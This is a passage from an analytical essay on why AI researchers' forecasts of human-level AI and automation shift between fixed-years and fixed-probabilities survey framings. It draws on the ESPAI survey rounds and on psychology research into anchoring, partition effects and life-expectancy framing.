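| Surgeon | 10 | 10% | 5% |
| Truck driver | 20 | 90% | 75% |
| Retail salesperson | 20 | 90% | 60% |
| Surgeon | 50 | 90% | 50% |
| AI researcher | 50 | 50% | 10% |
| One of the last occupations | 50 | 10% | 3.5% |
| All occupations (FAOL) | 50 | 10% | 3% |

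The halves agree only about truck drivers at 10 years. In the other seven rows, the fixed-years half gave the lower probability. The two largest differences, both 40 percentage points, are at 50 years.

The gap in years also differs between occupations. For surgeons, the 50% date was 30 years away in one half of the respondents and 50 in the other. For AI researchers, the halves already differed at low probabilities, with a 10% chance after 25 years in one and 50 in the other. For truck drivers, they differed only at high probabilities. The fixed-probabilities half reached 90% after 20 years, and the fixed-years half reached it between 20 and 50 years.

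The gap appears only in the upper tail of the truck driver forecasts, but throughout the AI researcher forecasts. It seems to grow with distance from the present. When people expect something soon, only the upper part of their forecast lies decades ahead, so the gap appears only there. When they expect something late, even a 10% chance is decades away, so the gap appears at low probabilities too.

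*Chance date bias*, a short AI Impacts page about the effect, describes the fixed-years curves as "consistently a little flatter" than the others. That fits the truck driver answers, where the curves meet at 10 years and then separate.

The team always asked the occupation questions as one block, so the eight rows are not independent tests. If the fixed-years half happened to include more people sceptical about automation, their scepticism would affect every row.

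### Retail salespeople and full automation in 2023

The larger 2023 sample makes an unlucky split of that kind much less likely. In Adamczewski's figures for retail salespeople, the median forecast in the fixed-years half was a 50% chance by 2043. About 85% of the fixed-probabilities half gave an earlier year for a 50% chance.

The two halves also differed widely at high probabilities. The median fixed-years respondent gave a 90% chance by 2073, while at least 85% of the fixed-probabilities half named an earlier year for 90%. Refusal to commit among the fixed-years respondents does not explain this gap, since more than a quarter of them gave a 100% chance by 2073.

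For FAOL, the two halves were closer together in 2023 than in 2016, at least where they can be compared. In 2023, the median fixed-probabilities respondent expected a 10% chance within 40 years, and the median fixed-years respondent gave 10% for 50 years. In 2016, the fixed-probabilities half gave a 10% chance within 50 years, and the fixed-years half gave 3% for the same period.

The fixed-years half reached a 10% chance of HLMI after 10 years, twice the 5 years in the fixed-probabilities half. For FAOL, the dates were 50 and 40 years, a ratio of 1.25. If the framing multiplied every forecast by the same factor, doubling the date for HLMI would mean 80 years for FAOL, not 50. This counts somewhat against a constant ratio, but it is weak evidence because the dates are medians of very rounded answers.

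The answers also don't show how far apart the halves were on the 50% date for FAOL. The median fixed-probabilities respondent put it 70 years away, but the fixed-years questions stopped at 50 years, where the median answer was 10%. The 50% date is therefore an extrapolation for most of the fixed-years half, as it was for HLMI in 2016.

### A larger effect from the choice of event

The gap between HLMI and FAOL is much larger than the gap between the two framings. The pooled 50% date for FAOL was later than the one for HLMI by 75 years in the 2016 survey, 104 years in 2022 and 69 years in 2023. The two framings for HLMI were 17 years apart in 2022 and 2023.

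In 2023, switching the framing alone added 5 or 10 years to the median 10% dates, while switching from HLMI to FAOL alone added 35 or 40 years.

The same is true of the 2016 answers. With fixed probabilities, the median 50% date was 40 years away for HLMI and 90 years away for FAOL. With fixed years, the median chance within 20 years was 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for FAOL, a factor of a thousand.

These answers are in the wrong order. Machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, so FAOL should come no later than HLMI. Grace and colleagues write that they don't know the reason for the difference. They mention that the FAOL question had a longer lead-in and that only the HLMI question asked people to assume no major disruption to science. The choice between fixed years and fixed probabilities can't be the reason, because the difference appears within each framing.

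Some wording effects are therefore much larger than the framing gap. A reader comparing two surveys should first check whether they asked about the same event, and then whether they used the same framing.

### Narrow tasks in 2016

The 2016 survey also covered 32 narrow tasks, such as composing a hit song or beating professional poker players. Each respondent got four of them at random and estimated when each would be feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it in under a year if it chose to.

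AI Impacts published the medians for all 32 tasks in both framings. For 28 tasks, the half of respondents given fixed years made later forecasts than the other half at one or more comparable points and earlier forecasts at none. For five of these tasks, the two halves agreed at 10 years and differed after that. Two tasks had mixed results, and for the remaining two the fixed-years half made earlier forecasts.

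The comparison is especially direct for seven tasks because, for each one, the median fixed-probabilities respondent gave 10 years for a 50% chance and 20 years for a 90% chance. If the halves had agreed, the fixed-years medians would have been 50% at 10 years and 90% at 20 years.

| Task | Chance within 10 years, fixed years | Chance within 20 years, fixed years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place | 65% | 95% |
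| Produce a song that passes for a particular artist's | 60% | 75% |
| Build a 3D model of a scene from a short video | 50% | 70% |
| Write simple Python code from examples | 50% | 79% |
| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km with a two-legged robot | 30% | 70% |
| Compose a US Top 40 song | 27.5% | 50% |
| Work out the equations that govern a virtual world | 20% | 40% |

On average, the fixed-years medians were lower than the fixed-probability answers implied, by 7 percentage points at 10 years and 22 points at 20 years. As with truck drivers, the gap was larger at the later date. At 10 years, the fixed-years medians were lower for three of the seven tasks, higher for two and the same for two. At 20 years, they were lower for six of the seven.

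The largest gaps are bigger than any in the HLMI results. For example, one task was to defeat the best Go players after training on only as many games as those players have played. The median fixed-probabilities respondent expected a 50% chance of this within 8.5 years, while the median fixed-years respondent gave it a 25% chance within 20 years.

The two exceptions are transcribing speech and translating a newly discovered language using a single document that exists in both languages. For the translation task, the fixed-probabilities half gave 10, 20 and 50 years for chances of 10%, 50% and 90%, and the fixed-years half gave chances of 20%, 50% and 95% for those dates. The results were mixed for the imitation song and assembling any LEGO set, where the fixed-years half was more optimistic than the fixed-probabilities half at 10 years and less optimistic at 20.

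The exceptions probably don't need individual explanations. Zhang and colleagues reprint the 2016 answers for 20 of the tasks, and each of those medians comes from only 10 to 29 people. With groups that small, a few optimists could easily reverse the order for one task. The overall pattern is harder to attribute to chance, although the 32 comparisons share some respondents because each person answered four questions.

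Much better data exist for the later ESPAI rounds, but they are unpublished. In 2023, each of 39 tasks received about 250 forecasts, roughly 125 in each framing. Grace and colleagues state that the fixed-years forecasts were systematically later in both 2022 and 2023, but their published task dates combine the two framings.

### Nearer dates in 2019

The results of the 2019 survey are the hardest to reconcile with the claim that the fixed-years framing always produces later forecasts. Zhang and colleagues asked about 22 milestones, most of them taken from the 2016 list. For these questions, they changed the fixed years from 10, 20 and 50 years ahead to 1, 5 and 10, but kept the fixed probabilities at 10%, 50% and 90%.

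With the nearer dates, the usual gap often reversed. For at least eight of the 22 milestones, the fixed-years half gave earlier forecasts wherever the medians allow a comparison. These included self-driving cars, folding laundry, and matching the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition. The fixed-years half still gave clearly later forecasts for translation, Top 40 songs, and winning a hacking competition. Results for the remaining milestones were less clear.

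Four tasks appear in both surveys and had a 2019 fixed-probabilities median of exactly 10 years for a 50% chance:

| Task | 2016: years to 50% | 2016: chance within 10 years | 2019: years to 50% | 2019: chance within 10 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Write simple Python code | 10 | 50% | 10 | 70% |
| Write a history essay | 7 | 25% | 10 | 85% |
| Fold laundry | 5.5 | 55% | 10 | 80% |
| Recognize an object after one image | 8 | 25% | 10 | 60% |

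Between the two surveys, the fixed-probabilities dates stayed the same or moved later, while the fixed-years probabilities rose for all four tasks. The 2019 questions were harder to satisfy because a lab had to have achieved the milestone and made it public, and the essay had to be ten pages long and written for a college class. That could explain why the dates moved later, but not why the probabilities rose.

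The obvious difference is that 10 years was the nearest date fixed-years respondents saw in 2016 and the furthest in 2019. The evidence is thin, since each median in the table comes from 11 to 23 people. Choosing tasks with a 2019 date of 10 years also favors ones where the fixed-probabilities group happened to be cautious, so the reversal looks neater in the table than it was across all 22 milestones.

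The same survey did produce the usual gap for human-level AI, where the fixed dates went out to 50 years. The gap seems to depend at least partly on which dates the surveyor offers, because it also appeared in 2016, when researchers forecast the same kinds of task with the more distant dates. Without the 2016 result, the difference might mean only that framing matters less for things people expect soon.

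### Respondents outside AI

Before the 2016 survey, the team tried its questions on workers from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people do short tasks for pay. AI Impacts reports that these workers also gave later forecasts for AI events when asked for the probability by a given year. Its page gives no figures for the pilot, so we can't tell whether the effect was as large as it was among researchers. But the result suggests that the gap isn't peculiar to people who build AI systems.

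A later survey gave both framings to researchers and to the public. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, asked 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults when an AI system would exist that has subjective experience, meaning that it perceives or feels things from a point of view of its own. Some respondents gave probabilities for 2024, 2034 and 2100, and the others gave the years in which the probability would be 10%, 50% and 90%. Their median forecasts were:

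| Respondents | Years for 10%, 50% and 90% | Chance by 2024, 2034 and 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI researchers | 2030, 2050, 2100 | 1%, 25%, 70% |
| US public | 2030, 2050, 2075 | 5%, 30%, 60% |

The usual gap appears for 2100. Researchers put the chance at 90% when asked with fixed probabilities and 70% when asked with fixed years. The public's median reached 90% by 2075 with fixed probabilities, but was only 60% for 2100 with fixed years.

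However, Dreksler and colleagues found no significant difference between the framings in the 50% dates (p = 0.88). To get these dates, they replaced the gamma curve with several more flexible ones and kept a fit only if it came within one year or one percentage point of every answer. Poor fits are therefore unlikely to explain the result.

The framing did affect the answers. The average curves for the two framings are close together at 50% only because they cross in the 2040s. Among researchers, the average chance by 2030 was 30% with fixed years and 15% with fixed probabilities. The averages were almost equal by 2050, at 49% and 52%, and were 66% and 77% by 2100. The public's curves also cross, with averages of 34% and 18% by 2030 and 64% and 78% by 2100.

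The fixed-years framing therefore produced flatter curves here too. It had also moved the middle of the forecast later for HLMI, but it didn't do that here. Whether it made people look more or less sceptical depends on which year of the forecast you look at.

Two features of the survey make it a weak test of the gap in ESPAI. The first is that everyone answered another question before being split between the two framings. It asked for the earliest year in which an AI system would more likely than not have subjective experience, with the options 2024, 2034, "2100 or later" and "never". Everyone had already given a rough 50% date and seen the same list of years. If people tried to stay consistent with that answer, their 50% dates would be similar in either framing.

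The other problem affects the top of the curve. Dreksler and colleagues point out that fixed-probabilities respondents could not choose "never", which may have made their forecasts too early. On a separate question, the median member of the public gave a 25% chance that AI will *never* have subjective experience, so at least half of the public could not consistently name a year by which the chance would reach 90%. Yet about 360 of the roughly 380 members of the public in the fixed-probabilities group gave a usable year for 90%. Some of the gap in 2100 probably comes from people who named a year because they were asked for one.

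Respondents also guessed what other people would say, and in these guesses, unlike in their own forecasts, the fixed-years framing produced the earlier date. Researchers in the fixed-years group guessed that the typical AI expert would give a 50% chance by 2034, while those in the fixed-probabilities group guessed about 2050. Dreksler and colleagues say it is unclear whether this difference comes from the form of the question or from what people believe about others' opinions.

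## Anchoring and other explanations

No study has established why researchers give later AI forecasts when they answer in probabilities than when they answer in years. Psychologists have found several habits of judgement that could produce the gap, mostly in work on quantities unrelated to AI. Each habit implies a particular pattern of answers, so the survey medians can provide evidence for or against it, though nobody designed the surveys to test these explanations.

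Any explanation must account for how the gap between fixed-year and fixed-probability answers varies. The gap appears throughout the HLMI forecast but only at the later dates for truck driving, and it often reversed when Zhang and colleagues offered nearer dates in 2019.

### Starting from a best guess or from even odds

The best-known candidate is anchoring, which Tversky and Kahneman describe in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) as starting from some number and adjusting it too little. In one demonstration, they spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on. They then asked people to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who had seen a 10 and 45% among people who had seen a 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

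The starting number can also come from a person's own unfinished calculation. High school students had five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, which equals 40,320. Their median guess was 2,250, and the median was 512 among students who saw the same product written from 1 up to 8.

Tversky and Kahneman apply this idea to the two ways of asking about an uncertain quantity. Suppose someone has to name a level that the Dow Jones average has a 90% chance of staying below. They start from their best guess and move up, but not far enough. For the 10% level they move down, again not far enough, so their range is too narrow. In most of the studies available in 1974, the true value fell outside people's 1% to 99% range about 30% of the time, when it should have been 2%.

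Now suppose the same person has to say how likely the Dow is to exceed a given level. They may start from even odds, or let the stated level influence their estimate of the Dow. Either way, their answer ends up too close to 50%.

Tversky and Kahneman compared the two methods using 24 quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking. For each quantity, people in one group named a value that they thought had either a 10% or a 90% chance of being too high. A second group was given the first group's median answers and gave the odds that the true value was above or below each one. If the method made no difference, the second group should have answered 9 to 1. Their median answer was 3 to 1, or 75% instead of 90%.

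The first group underestimated how often these events would happen, and the second group overestimated it. Events that the first group gave a 10% chance happened 24% of the time, while events that the second group gave an average chance of 34% happened 26% of the time.

This is the same contrast as in ESPAI, with dates in place of distances. Since 3 is the square root of 9, one can turn the result into a rule of thumb:

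odds in the fixed-years framing = √(odds in the fixed-probabilities framing).

Under this rule, 90% becomes 75%, 50% stays at 50% and 10% becomes 25%. The experiment supports only the 9-to-1 case, and the other conversions are extrapolations. The rule keeps respondents in the same order of optimism, so one can apply it directly to medians.

This explanation works well at high probabilities. In the 2016 medians from AI Impacts, the half of respondents given fixed probabilities put a 90% chance on automating truck driving within 20 years, while the half given fixed years put it at 75%. For the seven narrow tasks that the fixed-probabilities group gave a 90% chance at 20 years, the fixed-years medians averaged 68%. The 2024 survey about subjective experience fits too, since its fixed-years curve was flatter and crossed the fixed-probabilities curve close to 50%.

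At low probabilities, the square-root rule predicts a difference in the wrong direction. The fixed-probabilities half gave a 10% chance of automating surgeons within 10 years and of full automation of labor within 50. A pull towards even odds should have raised these to about 25% in the fixed-years half, but the medians there were 5% and 3%. The mismatch is worst for HLMI, for which the fixed-years half gave a median chance of 1% within 10 years in 2016. Under the rule, a researcher who answered 1% would have started from a chance of about one in ten thousand, yet the fixed-probabilities half gave a 10% chance within 15 years.

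The rule also leaves 50% unchanged, so it cannot move the 50% date, the number people usually quote from these surveys. In 2023, the half of respondents given fixed probabilities put the chance of HLMI after 20 years at 50%, while the half given fixed years put it at 30%.

Anchoring could still affect the answers if people start from their own first answer. The questionnaires list dates and probabilities in rising order, so people might use their first answer as the starting point for the next. A researcher who writes 1% for 10 years, and then moves up too little for 20 and 40 years, gives low probabilities. One who writes 15 years for a 10% chance, and then moves up too little for 50% and 90%, gives early dates. Both end with numbers that are too small, like the students who multiplied upwards from 1. These errors would make timelines later in the fixed-year half than in the fixed-probability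 half, as the surveys found.

The 2019 survey is evidence against this version. Respondents gave their 10-year probability first in 2016 but last in 2019, after their answers for 1 and 5 years, so under this version it should have been lower in 2019. Instead, for the four tasks that allow a close comparison, the average of the medians rose from 39% to 74%.

### The dates on the list

The listed dates may be the anchors. A respondent who sees 10, 20 and 50 years may shift their forecast towards that range. The forecast would move later if they had expected robots to fold laundry in 5 years, and earlier if they had expected full automation of labor in 90.

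Fixed-years respondents should therefore be more sceptical about near milestones and more optimistic about distant ones. In 2016 they were more sceptical about most of the near ones, and this difference often disappeared when Zhang and colleagues changed the dates to 1, 5 and 10 years. But they were also more sceptical about distant milestones. The fixed-probabilities half put the 50% date for full automation of labor 90 years away, well beyond the last date on the fixed-years list, yet the fixed-years half gave a lower chance at 50 years than the fixed-probabilities half did. For HLMI in 2023, there was little room for anchoring to shift answers in either direction, because the fixed-probabilities half put the 50% date 20 years away, which was the middle date on the fixed-years list.

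A related explanation is that answers depend on how many dates the question lists. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, show that people's probabilities lean towards an even split over whatever events the analyst has listed. They suggest that people start by giving every listed event the same probability and then adjust too little for what they know. Three dates divide the future into four periods, the last of which includes "never". An even split gives each period 25%, so the cumulative probabilities for the three dates are 25%, 50% and 75%, whatever the dates are.

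Clemen and Ulu (2008), in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, study the same bias for quantities that vary continuously, as dates do. They model a stated probability as a mixture of what a person's evidence supports and a term for the even split. For three dates, a simple version is

stated chance by date i = (1 − w) × F(tᵢ) + w × i/4,

where F is the person's own cumulative curve and w, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the even split.

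This explanation fits the change between 2016 and 2019 better than any other. When 10 years moved from first to last on the list, the probability that an even split would assign to it rose from 25% to 75%, and the average answer for the four tasks rose from 39% to 74%. The match is striking, but it rests on four selected tasks with few respondents each.

For HLMI, the even split doesn't explain the gap at all. Drawing straight lines between the 2023 medians of the fixed-probabilities half gives chances of about 23%, 50% and 77% at 10, 20 and 40 years. These are within two points of an even split, so no value of w produces a noticeable gap, yet the fixed-years half answered 10%, 30% and 50%. In 2016, the even split should have raised the fixed-years probabilities at all three dates, but they were too low.

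People also may not see four periods. Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich showed in 2003 that small changes in wording alter how people divide up the possibilities. People asked how likely it is that Sunday will be hotter than any other day next week lean towards one half, because they think of two outcomes. If they are asked how likely it is that the hottest day next week will be Sunday, they lean towards one seventh. A respondent could read the fixed-years question as three separate yes-or-no questions, and splitting each one evenly would then be the same as starting from even odds. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a preregistered replication, supports the basic effect but finds it more dependent on context than expected.

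### "Fifty-fifty" for "no idea"

Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, concluded that some people who answer 50% are using the expression "fifty-fifty" to say they have no idea, rather than giving a probability. They studied surveys about unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer, in which an implausible number of people had answered 50. The extra 50s disappeared when the researchers replaced the open question with a scale that had explicit options.

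The habit is common. *Die-by Framing both Lengthens and Shortens Life* (Comerford and Robinson, 2017) describes the 2006 round of a large American survey of older people, in which 23% of those who answered put their chance of living to 75 at 50%. Interviewers asked these people a follow-up question to find out what they meant, and only 37% of them thought that dying before 75 and dying after were equally likely.

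ESPAI uses open answer boxes, so fixed-years respondents could also default to 50%. Fixed-probabilities respondents can't, because the 50% is already in the question and they have to name a year. Extra 50% answers would raise the average probability at early dates and lower it at late ones, which would flatten the curve. They would also tend to pull medians to exactly 50%. The 2023 fixed-years medians for HLMI at 40 years and for retail salespeople at 20 years were both exactly 50%, so this may be part of the explanation.

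Respondents writing 50% to mean "no idea" cannot explain the 20-year figure for HLMI, because extra answers of 50% cannot lower a median from 50% to 30%. Measuring how much such answers contribute at other dates would require counting the 50% answers in the individual responses, especially those from people who wrote 50% for all three dates.

### Asking when suggests that it will happen

A researcher who thinks there is a 40% chance that HLMI never exists can't truthfully name a year by which the chance of HLMI reaches 90%. But the fixed-probabilities question is worded as if there were one, so the researcher may answer as though HLMI were sure to arrive eventually.

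This can bring forward every date, including the one for 10%. Let q be the researcher's probability that the event never happens. If they set that possibility aside, their curve rises from F(t) to F(t)/(1 − q). Someone with the same beliefs in the fixed-years half has no reason to set it aside, and reports F(t). So at every date

fixed-years chance = (1 − q) × fixed-probabilities chance.

With q at 40%, the fit for HLMI is surprisingly good. The table again interpolates linearly between the fixed-probabilities medians where there is no direct answer.

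| HLMI | 10 years | 20 years | 40 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016, fixed probabilities | under 10% | 18% | 50% |
| The same, times 0.6 | under 6% | 11% | 30% |
| 2016, fixed years | 1% | 10% | 30% |
| 2023, fixed probabilities | 23% | 50% | 77% |
| The same, times 0.6 | 14% | 30% | 46% |
| 2023, fixed years | 10% | 30% | 50% |

The value of 40% comes from the two cells where the fixed-probabilities median was exactly 50%, so the match there is partly built in. The other cells are a fairer test, and the match there is also close. But any effect that cut fixed-years probabilities by two fifths would fit equally well, and we can't tell from the medians whether researchers have this much doubt about HLMI.

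There is better evidence that people will name a year they don't believe in, since many members of the public seem to have done so in the survey by Dreksler and colleagues. Researchers rarely answered "never" for HLMI in ESPAI, which could mean that few doubted it would ever arrive, or that the question led them to ignore their doubts.

The same formula does badly for jobs. The median fixed-years respondent in 2016 gave a 91.5% chance that machines could replace retail salespeople within 50 years, which leaves at most 8.5% for "never". The other half of respondents gave 90% for 20 years, so the formula predicts about 82% from the fixed-years half, but their answer was 60%. For AI researchers, the formula would need an 80% chance that machines never do AI research to turn 50% into 10% at 50 years. That is twice the doubt needed for HLMI, even though HLMI includes doing AI research.

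### When no route comes to mind

People often judge how likely something is by how easily they can imagine it. Tversky and Kahneman asked how many committees one could form from 10 people. The median guess was 70 for committees of two and 20 for committees of eight. The correct answer for both is 45, because every choice of two members leaves out a group of eight. People guessed higher for small committees because those are easier to picture. Tversky and Kahneman add that people may badly underestimate the risks of an undertaking when its dangers are hard to imagine.

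A fixed-years respondent is asked how likely HLMI is to exist in 10 years. If they can't picture how that would happen, they may write 0% or 1%. A fixed-probabilities respondent can't answer this way because the question fixes the probability at 10%, so they have to name a year even if they can't picture how HLMI would be developed.

Respondents in the fixed-years half should therefore give near-zero answers for milestones that nobody can see a way to reach, but not for milestones that engineers are already working on. The 2016 results fit this pattern. The median probability within 20 years was 1% for automating the job of AI researcher and 0.01% for full automation of labor, compared with 75% for automating the job of truck driver. A pull towards even odds cannot explain the low answers.

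The next step of the argument is less secure. HLMI might arrive by any of several routes, and Tversky and Kahneman report that people underestimate the chance that at least one of several things happens. In an experiment by Maya Bar-Hillel, people preferred betting on an event with a 50% chance to betting that they would draw at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag that was 10% red, which happens 52% of the time. But every route to HLMI also requires a series of steps to succeed, and people overestimate the chance that all the steps in a series will succeed. They preferred betting on seven red marbles in a row from a bag that was 90% red, which happens 48% of the time, to betting on the same 50% event. For a technology with many possible routes of many steps each, the two errors bias estimates in opposite directions.

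The history of the surveys is the main evidence against this explanation. Between 2016 and 2023, the median chance of HLMI within 10 years rose from 1% to 10%, so many more researchers could apparently imagine a route. If failure to imagine one were the main cause, the gap should have shrunk, but the ratio between the two framings seems, if anything, to have grown. The fixed-years half also gave surgeons a 50% chance of being automatable within 50 years, while the other half gave 90%. Lack of imagination doesn't explain that difference either, because anyone who answers 50% can already imagine a route.

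### Living to 85 or dying by 85

People's estimates of their own life expectancy also depend on how the question is worded, which helps narrow down the possible explanations for the AI survey results. In *Life Expectancy as a Constructed Belief*, Payne, Sagara and colleagues (2013) asked some people for their chances of living to various ages and others for their chances of dying by those ages. In three studies with 2,300 respondents, answers to the "live to" questions implied lives 7 to 9 years longer on average than answers to the "die by" questions.

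Butler (2022), in a summary for financial professionals, gives the figures for age 85. One group put their chance of being alive at 55%, and another group put their chance of being dead by then at 68%. The two should add up to 100%, but they add up to 123%.

Both of these wordings fix the ages and ask for probabilities, so this isn't the ESPAI framing gap. One explanation, which Payne and colleagues tested by having people list their thoughts, is that a question about living calls to mind reasons for a long life and a question about dying calls to mind reasons for a short one. More generally, whichever outcome the surveyor names seems likelier. (The effect isn't universal. *Eliciting Survival Expectations of the Elderly in Low-Income Countries*, which compares the two wordings in India, notes that earlier studies of such wording had mixed results.)

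If the same thing happened in ESPAI, the fixed-years framing would produce earlier forecasts, because it draws attention to HLMI existing by a certain date, which should make that outcome seem likelier. The forecasts are actually later, so focusing on the named outcome is either unimportant here or has a stronger effect under the fixed-probabilities framing, where the question assumes the outcome will happen.

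Comerford and Robinson made the comparison most relevant to ESPAI by asking some of their 417 British respondents for probabilities at fixed ages and others to name an age. When respondents gave probabilities, the "die by" wording shortened their expected lives by about 7 years, as in the earlier result. When they named an age, the effect reversed, and "die by" lengthened expected lives by 3 years. A second study with a representative British sample also found the reversal, with an average age of 83.5 for "die by" and 81.7 for the other wording.

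With the "die by" wording, people who gave probabilities implied a death nine years earlier than people who named an age. Together, the published differences imply almost no gap with the "live to" wording. But *A short note on measuring subjective life expectancy* (Rappange, van Exel and Brouwer, 2016) found a gap with that wording in a representative Dutch sample. Survival probabilities implied a life expectancy of 83.6 years, while people who named an age directly said 80.2.

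AI Impacts writes that it has not seen the framing gap outside AI forecasts. The Dutch result is a close parallel, with probabilities again giving the later date. But the British gap ran in the opposite direction for "I die by 85", which, like "HLMI exists by 2043", describes an event happening by a deadline. It therefore seems unlikely that asking for probabilities generally makes people put events later. The comparison is limited, though, because a named age is not quite a 50% date and people know far more about human lifespans than about HLMI.

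### Example odds and extinction

The largest wording effect in this area came from changing how a question asked for a probability, not from anything to do with dates. In 2023, Ezra Karger and colleagues asked college graduates how likely humanity is to go extinct by 2100, and the median answer was 5%. In a follow-up, they first showed people examples of low odds, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, then asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median became 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. For extinction caused by AI, the median fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million. Grace and colleagues cite this difference of nearly six orders of magnitude as a warning about their own survey, though they think expertise and quantitative training might make AI researchers less susceptible.

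Karger and colleagues changed both the examples and the form of the answer, so it is unclear which change mattered. Either way, many people evidently had no settled estimate for an event they had never had to think about in terms of probability.

If percentage boxes discourage tiny answers, ESPAI's fixed-years probabilities for early dates are too high. Without that effect, the fixed-years forecasts would be even later and the framing gap larger, so the effect can't be what causes the gap. The researchers' medians of 0% and 0.01% for full automation of labor also suggest that many of them were willing to write very small numbers.

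### Predictions and a way to test them

None of these explanations fits all the results, so there may be no single cause. Even spreading and anchoring on even odds best fit the results for milestones that people expect within a couple of decades. For HLMI, the suggestion that the event will come fits best, though failures of imagination may also contribute at the earliest dates.

| Explanation | What it predicts for fixed-years answers | Fits | Does not fit |
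| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Even odds as the starting point | Flatter curve, same 50% date | Truck drivers, narrow tasks at 20 years, subjective experience | HLMI, and nearly all answers below 50% |
| First answer as the starting point | Low probabilities, more so at later dates | HLMI, truck drivers | Higher 10-year answers in 2019 |
| Listed dates as anchors | Later forecasts for near events, earlier for distant ones | Most narrow tasks, the 2019 reversal | HLMI, full automation of labor |
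| Even spreading | Pull towards 25%, 50% and 75% | Narrow tasks, the 2019 reversal | HLMI |
| "50%" for "no idea" | Too many answers of 50% | Some medians of exactly 50% | HLMI at 20 years in 2023 |
| Suggestion that the event will come | Lower by the same proportion at every date | HLMI | Retail salespeople, AI researchers |
| No route comes to mind | Near-zero answers for remote events at early dates | Full automation of labor and HLMI in 2016 | Surgeons at 50 years, no shrinking of the gap by 2023 |

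Repeating Tversky and Kahneman's experiment with HLMI could distinguish most of these explanations. One group would name the years for 10%, 50% and 90%. Suppose their medians were 5, 20 and 50 years, as in 2023. A second group would give probabilities for those dates. With no framing effect, they would answer 10%, 50% and 90%. If asking for years suggests that HLMI will come, and people have 40% doubt that it will, the second group would answer 6%, 30% and 54%. If the problem is that people can't think of a route to HLMI, only the 5-year answer would fall far below 10%.

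The square-root rule for even odds and a complete even split both give 25%, 50% and 75% here, so separating them takes two more groups, one shown 2, 5 and 20 years and the other 20, 50 and 100. Even spreading pulls the 20-year answer towards 75% in the first group and 25% in the second, while even odds pull it towards 50% in both. Another pair of groups would test whether the dates themselves act as anchors, with one shown 5, 20 and 30 years and the other 15, 20 and 100. Even spreading predicts the same 20-year answer in both groups because 20 is the middle date in each list, but if people anchor on the dates, the second group should give 20 years a lower probability.

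A final pair of groups would first give the probability that HLMI never arrives, then answer the original two versions, with "never" allowed in place of a year. If the gap between the versions shrinks in these groups, the usual fixed-probabilities question was leading people to ignore their doubts that HLMI will ever arrive. An explicit "no idea" option in every group would give people who don't know an alternative to answering 50%. The design would have eight groups, and the 1,714 people who answered the HLMI question in 2023 would have been enough to put over 200 in each. With groups of that size, chance would rarely make two groups differ by more than 10 percentage points in the share of people giving at least a 50% probability.

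## Experiments on the two formats outside AI

Psychologists and decision analysts have compared the two kinds of question on quantities whose true values they could look up, such as the populations of countries. They usually call the counterpart of the fixed-years framing a *fixed-value* method. Because they knew the answers, they could measure calibration, which is how well stated probabilities match how often people are right. Their results provide a lot of evidence about how wide people's forecasts are, but much less about why a whole forecast would move to a later date.

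### Naming an interval and judging one

*Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration* (Hansson, Juslin and Winman, 2003) reports an experiment with 40 undergraduates. It introduces the experiment with the example of asking a banker about next year's interest rate. You can ask the banker for a range that has a 90% chance of containing the rate, or you can name a range and ask how likely the rate is to fall inside it.

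Twenty of the students gave intervals for the populations of countries that a computer picked at random from a list of 188. Each of them gave 120 intervals, 40 each at 50%, 75% and 100% certainty. The other twenty saw these same intervals and gave the probability that each one contained the true population, so neither group had harder questions.

Hansson and colleagues measured overconfidence as average confidence minus the share of intervals that contained the true figure. The students who judged intervals were overconfident by about 10 percentage points. The students who produced them were significantly more overconfident (p = 0.004), and the published test statistics imply a difference of about 16 points. Averaged over the three confidence levels, the produced intervals should have contained the true population 75% of the time, but they contained it about half the time. The students who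 judged those intervals gave them an average probability of around 60%, so they had recognized much of the shortfall.

The judges then produced their own intervals for the same countries, and their overconfidence rose to about the first group's level. Unlike in ESPAI, the same people answered in both formats, and their answers conflicted even though they had just answered 120 questions in which they judged other people's intervals more realistically.

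In *Subjective Probability Intervals* (2004), Winman, Hansson and Juslin report two more experiments of this kind, in which the overconfidence almost vanished when people judged the intervals instead of producing them.

Both tasks differ somewhat from what ESPAI asks, because a fixed-years question names one cut-off ("by 2043"), while an interval has two ends. A 1999 comparison by Juslin, Wennerholm and Olsson is closer in this respect. Hansson and colleagues describe it as comparing producing intervals with judging a single cut-off, such as how likely it is that Burma has more than 10 million inhabitants. People tend to answer single cut-off questions fairly realistically, but when they produce intervals that they are 100% sure of, only about 40% of the true values typically fall inside.

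### Working from a few remembered examples

Hansson and colleagues explain the difference without assuming that people reason in a biased way. In their account, someone who doesn't know Burma's population thinks of a few other Asian countries whose populations they know, and treats those few as if they represented all of Asia.

This works well for judging an interval. If someone is asked whether Burma has between 25 and 60 million people, and one of the four countries they think of has a population in that range, they answer 25%. Any single answer may be far off, but the errors nearly cancel out over many questions, because the share in a random sample equals, on average, the share in the whole group.

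It works badly for producing an interval. Suppose the person recalls n countries and gives the range from the smallest to the largest as their 100% interval. Burma is one more Asian country, and it is equally likely to hold any rank among the n + 1. It falls outside the range if it is the smallest or the largest, so the chance that it falls inside is

1 − 2/(n + 1) = (n − 1)/(n + 1).

A "100%" interval based on three remembered countries has a 50% chance of containing the target, and one based on seven has only a 75% chance. Hansson and colleagues also found that "100%" intervals based on three countries contained the target half the time in a computer simulation with real population figures. To get the 40% typical of real people, the number of remembered countries would have to be between two and three.

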